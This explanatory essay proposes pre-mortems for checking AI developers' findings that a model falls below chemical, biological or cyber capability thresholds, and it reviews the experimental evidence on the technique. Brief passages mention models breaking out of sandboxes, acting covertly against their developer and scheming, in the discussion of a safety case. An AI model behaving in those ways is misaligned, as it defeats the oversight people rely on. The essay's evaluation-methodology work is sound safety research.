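# Pre-mortems on below-threshold capability determinations: assuming serious misuse happened anyway

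## What a below-threshold determination says and what a pre-mortem asks of it

In a pre-mortem, a facilitator tells a group that its plan or judgment has failed and asks the members to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for project teams. AI safety researchers have since proposed using it to check a developer's conclusion that a model is not capable enough to give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack, a biological weapon or some other large harm. If that conclusion is wrong, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and may learn of the mistake only after someone has exploited it.

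Several developers have published policies that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Before a release, staff and outside experts test the model, and the developer records which thresholds it reaches. A below-threshold determination is a record that the model stays under one of these thresholds.

### From threat model to verdict

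Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. The CB-2 wording is recent. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, Anthropic previously described the threshold in terms of help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and it regards the change as a clarification.

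Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results and was released with it on 22 September, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Anthropic judged that CB-2 had not been reached largely because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, a model three weeks older, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Most of the reasoning is therefore in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

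The assessment of Mythos 5.1 began with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and where the AI would help. For CB-2, the attacker is a well-resourced team without a top specialist, and the AI fills that gap throughout a long process that could fail at many points.

Evaluators can't responsibly test this by having people build a weapon, so they use safe proxy tasks and take a model's failure on them as a sign that it would fail at the dangerous task too. In one of them, five PhD-level biologists worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists, so that graders could see whether the model made up for the microbiologists' lack of expertise in plant pathology. Anthropic also ran two computational biology tasks with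 the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, one of which 57 human participants had already attempted. It asked experts in chemical and biological defence to develop scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4, where 4 stands for the rare insight of a world-leading expert.

The next part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The experts generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. The two computational tasks used the final version.

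The results were mixed. The biology experts gave a median score of 2, which means the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, and no expert had yet given any model a 4. In the crop exercise, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in that scenario, though specialists who could spot technical details that the model missed kept a modest edge.

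Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, but acknowledged "some uncertainty". It cited the model's weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. People reached this determination by weighing the scores without a formula, and others could have given the crop exercise more weight.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the successor models described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and it again decided that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quoted the new card's figures. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz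 agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it, and that the method might not detect when a model does cross the threshold.

### Three verdicts that are easy to confuse

A developer can report that it has ruled a capability out, that it cannot rule the capability out, or that it will treat the threshold as reached as a precaution. Only the first is a below-threshold determination.

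CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 belongs in that category because Anthropic looked at the evidence and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the models fall short. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it could not rule out uplift at the level of its then AI Safety Level 3. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with their other resources. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the matching safeguards. The case shows how the two cautious verdicts relate, since "cannot rule out" describes the evidence and "treat as reached" describes what the developer decides to do about it.

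Anthropic now treats the CB-1 threshold as reached, although its wording varies even within one document. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the body, it calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence and notes that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. After the test results, it writes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic regarded anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. Neither success nor failure at a proxy task proves whether a model would help in the real world, and a developer that treats the threshold as reached doesn't have to settle that question. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

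If Anthropic wrongly treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, legitimate biologists face needless restrictions. If it wrongly concludes that a model lacks CB-2 capabilities, attackers have help that the company did not plan for. To guard against this second error, Anthropic has given Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 expanded biological safeguards anyway, so neither model would be unprotected if the determination were wrong.

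An estimate below the threshold also does not rule a capability out. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that speed up AI research, which for its own work is a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz objected to the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 stays under it, because the central estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits came out at 2 or more. Given those results, it is defensible to say that the model probably does not meet the threshold, but not that the possibility has been ruled out. Mowshowitz reported that the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

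### The inability argument and its premises

A below-threshold determination rests on an inability argument, which is the argument that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) list this as one of four kinds of argument for the safety of advanced AI. The other three are that the system is under control, that it is trustworthy, and that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops an inability argument about cyberattacks into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

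They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until each piece is specific enough to test. A typical threat model in their template is a person without expertise whom the AI raises to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system. The model passes as safe if it does not enable an attacker to do these as well as someone from the next tier of skill. With the specifics of cyber removed, the argument has roughly these premises:

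1. The threat models include the easiest routes to serious harm, so that a model which is no help there is unlikely to help with anything harder.
2. The proxy tasks are good stand-ins, so that a model which fails them would fail at the real thing.
3. The evaluators elicited as much from the model as an attacker could.
4. The results stayed under the bar, and the bar was in the right place.
5. If a new kind of attack appears after release, the developer will notice it, revise the case and respond in time.

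The fifth premise concerns the developer's future conduct more than the model. Goemans and colleagues include it because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so they rely on monitoring instead. They add that the case needs more foresight when a model's weights are released for download, since the developer cannot take them back. The verdict on Opus 5.5 has a sixth premise, that the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 were disqualifying. An error in the older determination would carry over into the newer one.

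The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Even if the threat models are complete and the elicitation is thorough, the proxy tasks may demand a skill that real attackers don't need, so a model could fail the tests and still help attackers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some claims in their template could be false and invalidate the conclusion, and they recommend writing such doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the case.

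In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested how demanding this structure is on a small fragment of the same cyber case, with seven components that all have to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no claim has a second line of support. Barrett and colleagues note that a case with several separate arguments for the same claim might do better, but they still doubt that anyone can reach such confidence about premises that involve predictions.

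Even if the argument is flawed, for example because the proxy tasks are poor, the model may still be incapable of giving an attacker serious help. But if the model did give such help, and the conclusion follows from the premises, then at least one premise was false. In a pre-mortem, the facilitator states as a fact that the harm happened, and the participants have to work out which premises were false.

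### Klein's exercise and its neighbours

Klein described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. When a team has learned the details of a plan and is about to start, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming disloyal. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until every reason has been read. Afterwards the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. Intelligence analysts later adapted the exercise to test judgments instead of plans, and that version is the relevant one for a capability determination.

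A pre-mortem is similar to asking "What could go wrong?", but someone who has spent weeks on an assessment can answer that question with "not much". The pre-mortem rules out that answer by assuming that the failure happened. Explaining a future event as though it had already happened is called prospective hindsight, and psychologists have tested since the 1980s whether the change of tense improves the explanations.

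In a devil's advocate exercise, one person argues that Opus 5.5 has CB-2 capabilities, the assessors defend their assessment, and everybody knows that the advocate is playing a part. In a pre-mortem, nobody defends the assessment, because the assessors must also assume they were wrong. They often know best which results they had to explain away.

A pre-mortem also differs from testing the model. Red teamers and evaluators make new observations of what a model can do, whereas a pre-mortem produces only failure stories, which are specific accounts of how the determination came to be wrong and the harm followed. Each story is a hypothesis that still needs a test. Outside testing of the model does not amount to a review of the determination either. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, spent 10 business days testing Opus 5.5 before its release, focusing on AI research, and stated that it did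 not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The most similar method is the "What If?" analysis that American intelligence agencies teach. Analysts who are confident that an event will not happen assume that it has, reason backwards to a plausible chain of causes, and list signs to watch for. A pre-mortem starts from the same assumption but has to explain more. A "What If?" analyst might suppose that a team has developed a new weapon with the help of Opus 5.5 and then trace how it found its money, people and materials. That story could be entirely convincing without identifying any error in the determination. Participants in a pre-mortem must also identify which expert score, proxy task or assumption about the team misled the assessors.

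### Documented use

The direct precedent comes from Barrett and colleagues, who recommend a pre-mortem for the cyber-misuse inability case and suggest how to word the question. The recommendation is part of a wider proposal. They argue that developers have blind spots about their own systems, so the search for defeaters needs challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. They call the outsiders "safety-case red-teamers", who look for flaws in the argument, while ordinary red teamers test the model. They also supply a checklist of defeaters to start from. However, the safety case they examine is a template by Goemans and colleagues, not a developer's determination about a model on the market.

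There is little published evidence of pre-mortems being used on real determinations. For its chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists expert red teaming, uplift trials, the crop exercise and automated tests, but no pre-mortem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of the newest model before its release, but they too were testing the model rather than the determination.

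Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a pre-mortem, though it addresses a different danger, that of models acting against their developer's intentions. It presents the company's argument as numbered claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient, and lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than it believes. Claude also reviewed the assessment. It is useful that the company chose to disclose these defeaters, but it wasn't told to assume that the harm had already occurred when it listed them. A developer, institute or auditor may have run a full pre-mortem in private or published one elsewhere, but these documents include only a recommendation to hold one, with no report of anyone trying it.

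## What experiments show about explaining an outcome assumed to have happened

Research on prospective hindsight starts with *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, the researchers found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good.

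Between those instructions, the event changes from possible to certain and also moves from the future to the past. A facilitator could change only the certainty, with "Someone will misuse this model next year," or only the timing, with "Someone may already have misused this model without our noticing." The 30% figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each change, so a facilitator can't use it to tell which part of the wording matters.

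Certainty and timing may both matter. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, attributed the exercise's effect on confidence partly to certainty about the failure. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* instead varied the timing, asking people to imagine themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. It concluded that people's explanations shift over time between lasting and temporary causes. In a failure story about a capability determination, a lasting cause might be a proxy task that measures the wrong skill, and a temporary one might be a rushed week of testing. The date given for the assumed harm could therefore affect which kind of cause people think of.

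### How the 30% figure changed

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, cited the 1989 study as the research behind his method and wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But the 30% referred to the number of reasons people gave, and nobody had checked whether those reasons were correct. To check, a researcher would need to use an event with known causes and compare each answer with them.

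An example shows how much the two claims differ. Suppose a group lists ten reasons for a failure, and four of them are true causes. A 30% increase gives thirteen reasons. If the three new ones are all wrong, the group still has only four true causes, and the share of correct reasons drops from 40% to 31%. If the three new ones are all right, the group has seven true causes, 75% more than before. Both results are consistent with the 1989 study's findings.

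A later management textbook strays further from the study by crediting the claimed 30% gain to imagining what could go wrong, the ordinary question that Klein's exercise was meant to replace. A developer who cited Klein's sentence to justify a pre-mortem would be claiming a gain in accuracy that the study never measured.

### More reasons

Whether a pre-mortem produces more reasons depends on what it is compared with. Asking people to consider that something might happen is an easy comparison to beat. Elizabeth Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University tried a harder one, the worst-case scenario method, which also directs people's attention to bad outcomes.

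In one experiment, 72 people used either a pre-mortem or the worst-case method to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons and solutions they produced did not differ statistically significantly between the two methods. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan face to face, some alone and some in groups, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method. The two methods led to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so people who used the pre-mortem were approaching the plan differently even when they didn't write more.

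The gain appeared when people judged an unfamiliar plan but not when they judged their own. This might mean a pre-mortem helps outsiders more than the people who made a determination, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including task and setting.

The claim that a pre-mortem produces more reasons has moderate support. Pre-mortems produced more reasons than merely considering a possibility did, and in one of two experiments they also produced more than another method that focuses on failure.

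### Better reasons

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, which Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016. According to *The premortem*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

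A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They counted a risk as a "quality" risk if they rated it above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The plan came from a historical case, so the panel could also check whether the teams had found the rare and serious problems that the real project had missed. Teams using the pre-mortem identified significantly more quality risks and were better at finding the missed problems. In his dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop reported that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of his hypothesis tests.

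This experiment is much closer to a real assessment than most of the others. The participants were experienced, and some of the risks had a known answer. However, the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes only about 17 to 25 teams. People in the same team influence one another, so the effective sample size is smaller than 101.

The comparison with brainstorming also leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. Earlier research found that brainstorming groups come up with fewer unique ideas than individuals working alone. If the pre-mortem teams followed Klein's procedure and wrote alone first, that could explain some of the improvement even without the assumption that the plan had failed.

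The improvement may also come from people sharing what they already know. Klein describes a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. One team member, silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, said during the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. An evaluator who noticed a broken tool halfway through a capability test might likewise not mention it until a pre-mortem. Klein chose this example to promote his method, and it doesn't show how often pre-mortems bring out such information.

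The evidence that people give better reasons when they assume an outcome has happened is promising but narrow. It comes mostly from one experiment, and a panel's judgment that a risk is plausible is weaker evidence than the risk matching something that actually went wrong.

### Lower confidence

Veinott and her colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions included the pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The list of cons alone is an especially useful comparison because those students wrote down reasons against the plan without assuming that it had already failed. The pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

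The students then suggested solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem condition. That rise is reasonable if the solutions improved the plan, but a similar rise could mislead assessors reviewing a capability determination. If they think of a way to repair a weak test, they may feel more confident before anyone has run the repaired test, even though they have learned nothing new about the model.

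*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) applied the same idea to a cybersecurity scenario. Fifty-three students read an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their passwords. They rated their confidence in this plan from 0 to 100. Then one group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task.

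Confidence fell further in the pre-mortem group than in the other two (F(2,51) = 4.02, p = 0.024). The effect was large, at about four fifths of a standard deviation (d = 0.81). Only the pre-mortem group differed from the control group. Comparison with the control group is a less demanding test than comparison with a group that lists cons, because the control group had no reason to think about failure.

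The researchers also had 43 students do a pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion, and found no significant difference in confidence. The printed statistics don't match, because an F of 0.85 would give a p-value of about 0.36, while the reported p-value of 0.772 fits an F of about 0.085. The difference isn't significant on either reading. But 43 people are too few to show that the two formats work equally well, so the result gives little guidance on whether assessors should work alone or together.

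The largest set of experiments comes from Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*. It consists of three preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance, and a pilot. There were 2,345 participants in total:

| Task | Participants | Paid according to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting NBA basketball playoff results | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
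| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

In these studies, people first made a prediction or set a goal. Those doing a pre-mortem then imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others did the same for a good result or for one not described as good or bad, or did no such exercise. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. Some of that difference could come from the comparison group, since imagining success may raise confidence.

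Sanna and Schwarz (2004) tested a similar exercise and reported that students became less overconfident about an exam when they first listed reasons they might do poorly. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failed attempt to replicate this. The students were asked why they *might* do poorly and not, as in a pre-mortem, to assume that they had, so the failure doesn't contradict the other experiments. It does suggest that merely listing possible problems may not be enough.

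Of the four claims, lower confidence has the strongest support, because it has appeared in several kinds of task and in work by separate groups. The results still call for caution because participants can probably guess what the experimenter expects. It would be odd to report more trust in a plan after being told to assume that it failed completely. Klein was also one of the researchers in the 2010 experiment, though he had no part in the studies by Gandhi and her colleagues.

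### Blame on outside causes

Gandhi and colleagues (*Academy of Management Proceedings*, 2022) also coded each reason by whether it was within the person's control. They found that, as a side effect, people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort, which psychologists call a self-serving attribution bias.

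A similar bias could ruin a pre-mortem on a capability determination without anyone noticing. An assessor might be asked to explain why a model helped with a serious attack after its developer had judged it incapable of doing so. The assessor could say that the attacker was exceptionally skilled, that another company's software supplied the missing piece, or that nobody could have foreseen the method. Each explanation might be true, but none requires the assessor to reconsider a proxy task they designed or a low score they explained away. The session would then produce several convincing explanations without testing the determination.

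The participants in these studies were explaining their own failures, as assessors would be. The earlier experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the students who evaluated an epidemic plan or a password reset hadn't made those plans and had nothing to protect. The problem is a reason to include challengers who had no part in the determination. Facilitators can also set rules for the session to counter it.

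However, an outside cause isn't always an excuse. Basketball fans can't be expected to control an injury, but a developer should consider clever attackers and other available tools in its threat model. If an assessor blames such an attacker or tool, the facilitator can ask why the threat model left it out.

### Better decisions

For a capability determination, more reasons and less confidence are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Few experiments have measured that.

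The most encouraging result comes from a field study, *Premortem light* (2016). Researchers at Michigan Technological University studied 48 members of its officer-training programme as they attempted six unfamiliar challenges in small teams. Each team used a short version of the pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. The researchers later reported figures for 52 cadets, apparently from the same experiment, which show the same pattern, with fewer fouls and no change in planning or execution time.

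Each team served as its own comparison, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. But the tasks were short, and the cadets could act on a good idea within minutes. The usual method may also have involved less careful checking, in which case another structured method might have helped as much.

Gallop and his colleagues also provide some indirect evidence. An expert panel judged their pre-mortem teams' changes to the torpedo plan to be more effective, but nobody carried the changes out, so their actual effect was not tested.

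However, Gandhi and her colleagues found that participants who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to use an opportunity to improve their results, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction. This opportunity came after participants listed their reasons and before they reported their confidence, except in the anagram pilot, where they reported their confidence first. Those who had done a pre-mortem were less confident, but this apparently didn't lead them to act, perhaps because they had blamed causes that more research wouldn't change.

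The evidence that pre-mortems improve decisions is weak. The study of cadets found an improvement, but the much larger online studies did not, and none of them involved a decision like whether to release a model. A pre-mortem may make an assessor less confident without changing the determination they sign.

### Pre-mortems by language models

Developers could ask language models to do some of this work. Anthropic already has Claude review its own risk assessments, and a model can write hundreds of failure stories much faster than a group of experts could. But the limited evidence so far gives little reason to expect that simply asking a model for a pre-mortem will improve its judgment.

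In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the end of their training data. They compared 37 prompts, including a pre-mortem, with a plain request for a probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

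The four models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. The pre-mortem prompt improved the score by an estimated 0.008, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.774 after correction for the number of prompts). Asking the models to think step by step improved it by an estimated 0.011, which was also not significant. The only two prompts with significant effects made the forecasts worse.

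The pre-mortem prompt also made the models slightly more decisive rather than more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request and 17.2 for the step-by-step prompt. Perhaps any prompt that leads to longer reasoning has this effect, in which case the idea of failure did little by itself. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the result may not hold for current models.

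In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can say in advance which factual questions their forecasts will turn on. To find these questions, or cruxes, they had a model forecast the same event many times and looked for questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any of the forecasts.

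Both experiments grouped similar questions and measured the share of groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. For 59 college basketball games, the share was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the predictions did worse than chance. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% when shuffled. The Metaculus result combines eleven prompts, including a pre-mortem, so the pre-mortem might have done better or worse than the rest. The model making those predictions also hadn't seen the web searches behind the forecasts, but in the basketball experiment it had all the same information, and the gap remained.

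A crux in this sense is a point on which forecasts disagree, which isn't necessarily the reason a forecast turns out to be wrong. Even so, the result suggests a better way to use models in a review. A developer could have a model assess the same test results many times independently, and experts could then start from the assumptions on which the assessments differ. This comparison will miss any mistaken assumption that every assessment shares, so challengers would still have to find those themselves.

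Models do seem to benefit from thinking about failure when they have a concrete plan to write. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark that checks plans in a simulated world, added structured checks for possible consequences to GPT-5.4's prompt. Over 100 tasks, failures fell by an average of 1.48 per plan (95% interval 1.02 to 1.97). Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan from an average of 0.55 (interval 0.02 to 0.35, which only just excludes zero). The model checked for possible failures without assuming that one had happened, so this method isn't quite a pre-mortem. The benchmark could also count the failures, and nobody has a simulated world in which to check a capability determination.

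### From student plans to capability determinations

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers. The specialists who assess a frontier model have often spent weeks on the evidence, and their employer wants to release a product. The torpedo experiment shows that a pre-mortem can help experienced professionals, but its participants had no stake in the plan and only 45 minutes to consider it.

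EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems that experts had done as part of their real work over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the technique was very good at drawing out risks. The setting resembles AI safety in that serious accidents are rare and staff have to think about them before they happen. But the group chose to study the technique because the site already credited it with greatly improving risk identification, and a review of past sessions can't show what the same teams would have found with another method.

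A determination also differs from a plan because it is a judgment about what a model can already do, and changing the judgment doesn't change the model. Cadets who think their plan will fail can change it and see whether the new one works. For a determination, the equivalent of a better plan would be a better test, stronger safeguards or a delay, and the experiments provide little evidence about how people choose between those.

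The hardest difference to overcome is that basketball predictions turn out right or wrong within weeks, while a capability determination may never be tested. If Anthropic is wrong that Mythos 5.1 stays below CB-2, there may be no sign of it, because a dangerous model does no harm until someone capable and malicious uses it. Years without an attack could mean that the determination was correct, or that it was incorrect and nothing happened by luck. If an attack did happen, investigators would still have to find out what the model contributed and whether the attackers could have managed without it.

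A drop in confidence after a pre-mortem is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Suppose assessors are 95% sure of their determinations, and a pre-mortem brings them down to 80%. If 80% of their determinations are correct, their expected Brier score improves from 0.1825 to 0.16. If 95% are correct, it worsens from 0.0475 to 0.07. Researchers can find out which case applies in the sports experiments, but a developer usually can't, so it shouldn't treat a fall in confidence as proof that the exercise worked.

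Researchers could still test the technique by planting errors in a realistic set of test results, such as a proxy task that demands an irrelevant skill or a model that was missing an important tool. Expert reviewers would then either do a pre-mortem or list weaknesses in the ordinary way, with the same evidence and time to write alone. Researchers would count the planted errors each group found and the sound parts of the assessment it wrongly criticised. These counts would measure the ability to identify reasons correctly, which was the subject of Klein's 2007 claim.

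## How to set the question and run the session

A pre-mortem on a capability determination needs two documents before anyone meets. The first is the determination itself, set out as numbered premises. The second is the harm premise, which states what happened and which participants must accept as fact. The session can then follow Klein's steps fairly closely.

### The determination as numbered premises

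Participants can say which part of an argument failed only if they have the parts in front of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. Those assumptions include three premises of the inability argument: complete threat models, valid proxy tasks and full elicitation. For them, a proxy task is valid only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task, because an attacker who can reach the same end by another path doesn't need the skill the model lacked. They think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, but only if its evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as attackers do.

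The list might look like this for the determination that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It is a reconstruction from Anthropic's system card, because Anthropic did not lay out its reasoning in this form.

| No. | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The threat model covers the ways in which a model could replace scarce expertise | Anthropic's scenario of a well-resourced team without a top specialist |
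| 2 | A model that does poorly on the proxy tasks would also fail such a team in real work | The crop exercise, two computational biology tasks and the scenarios that experts scored |
| 3 | The evaluators got as much from the model as such a team would | For most of the expert work, a helpful-only version with web search, research tools and extended reasoning |
| 4 | The model's remaining weaknesses would stop the team | A median score of 2 out of 4, and expert reports of weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch |
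| 5 | Premises 1 to 4 stay true for as long as people can use the model | A forecast, which no test result can settle |

Putting the evidence beside each claim already exposes a gap in the support for premise 4. The evidence shows that the model has weaknesses, but not that they would stop anyone.

The premises also need definitions. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. They found no definition of severe harm in DeepMind's paper. They also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google. They had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above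 $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. When challengers have to invent a definition, the developer can reply that their failure stories are about a claim it never made.

### The harm premise

A weak harm premise might read:

> Imagine that someone misuses Mythos 5.1 next year and causes serious harm. What might have gone wrong?

A participant could answer with a large fraud, or with a team of world-leading specialists who used the model to tidy up their notes. Both answers fit the question, and neither contradicts the determination. A stronger version would read:

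> It is 1 September 2027. Investigators have confirmed that a group developed a new chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The group had no world-leading specialist and would have failed without the expertise that Mythos 5.1 supplied. Our determination that the model does not reach CB-2 was wrong. How did we make that mistake?

The assumed harm comes from the threshold's definition, so participants can't substitute a lesser misuse. CB-2 concerns the development of new weapons, so participants assume only that the group developed one. They don't have to imagine an attack, which keeps the discussion on the assessment.

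The date is a year after the model's release, which works only if the determination is still in force then. If the date is too late, participants can blame newer tools. Specialists will spend the session arguing that no such project could finish in time if the date is too early. The date is hard to choose when a developer has not said how long its determination lasts. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended asking for that period, the reasons for it, and what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

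The sentence about what would have happened without the model matters most. A capability threshold concerns uplift, the difference the model makes. Suppose a group had a 60% chance of success with its other resources and a 62% chance with the model. If the group succeeded, the result would be a catastrophe, but the determination could still be correct. An assessor can therefore explain the harm by saying "They would have managed anyway", without questioning any of the determination's premises. After a real attack, investigators might argue for years about whether the model was decisive, but the facilitator of a pre-mortem can stipulate that it was.

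The strong version specifies little else about the group or how it used the model. If the facilitator copied the phrase "well-resourced team" from the threat model, nobody could suggest that a small, poor group had done it, and premise 1 would go untested. Adding that the group used only a web browser and the standard interface would likewise leave premise 3 untested. The question does have to say that the group lacked a top specialist, because CB-2 is about replacing that person.

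Some thresholds specify the kind of attacker. CB-1, for example, concerns people with a basic technical background. A story in which the model gave decisive help to an expert might reveal a serious danger without showing that a CB-1 determination was wrong. The facilitator should record such a story separately, as a possible gap in the threshold.

Each participant should have to write at least one story that names an error by the assessors. Otherwise, even with a strong premise, participants can agree that the determination was wrong but add that nobody could have known. *Problems with Premortems* reports experiments in which people explaining their own imagined failures tended to blame causes outside their control. "We set the attacker profile by interviewing people from our own field, and none of them had worked with limited equipment" would meet the requirement, but "The attacker was exceptionally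 skilled" would not. This stops a whole group from listing only other people's faults, though some participants may name an error they consider trivial, and no experiment described so far has tested the rule.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a shorter question for safety cases: "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" It is easy to use, but it treats failure as hypothetical, specifies no harm and asks for a single reason, whereas Klein asks for every reason a person can think of. Asked for only one, several people could all give the best-known worry in the field and stop there.

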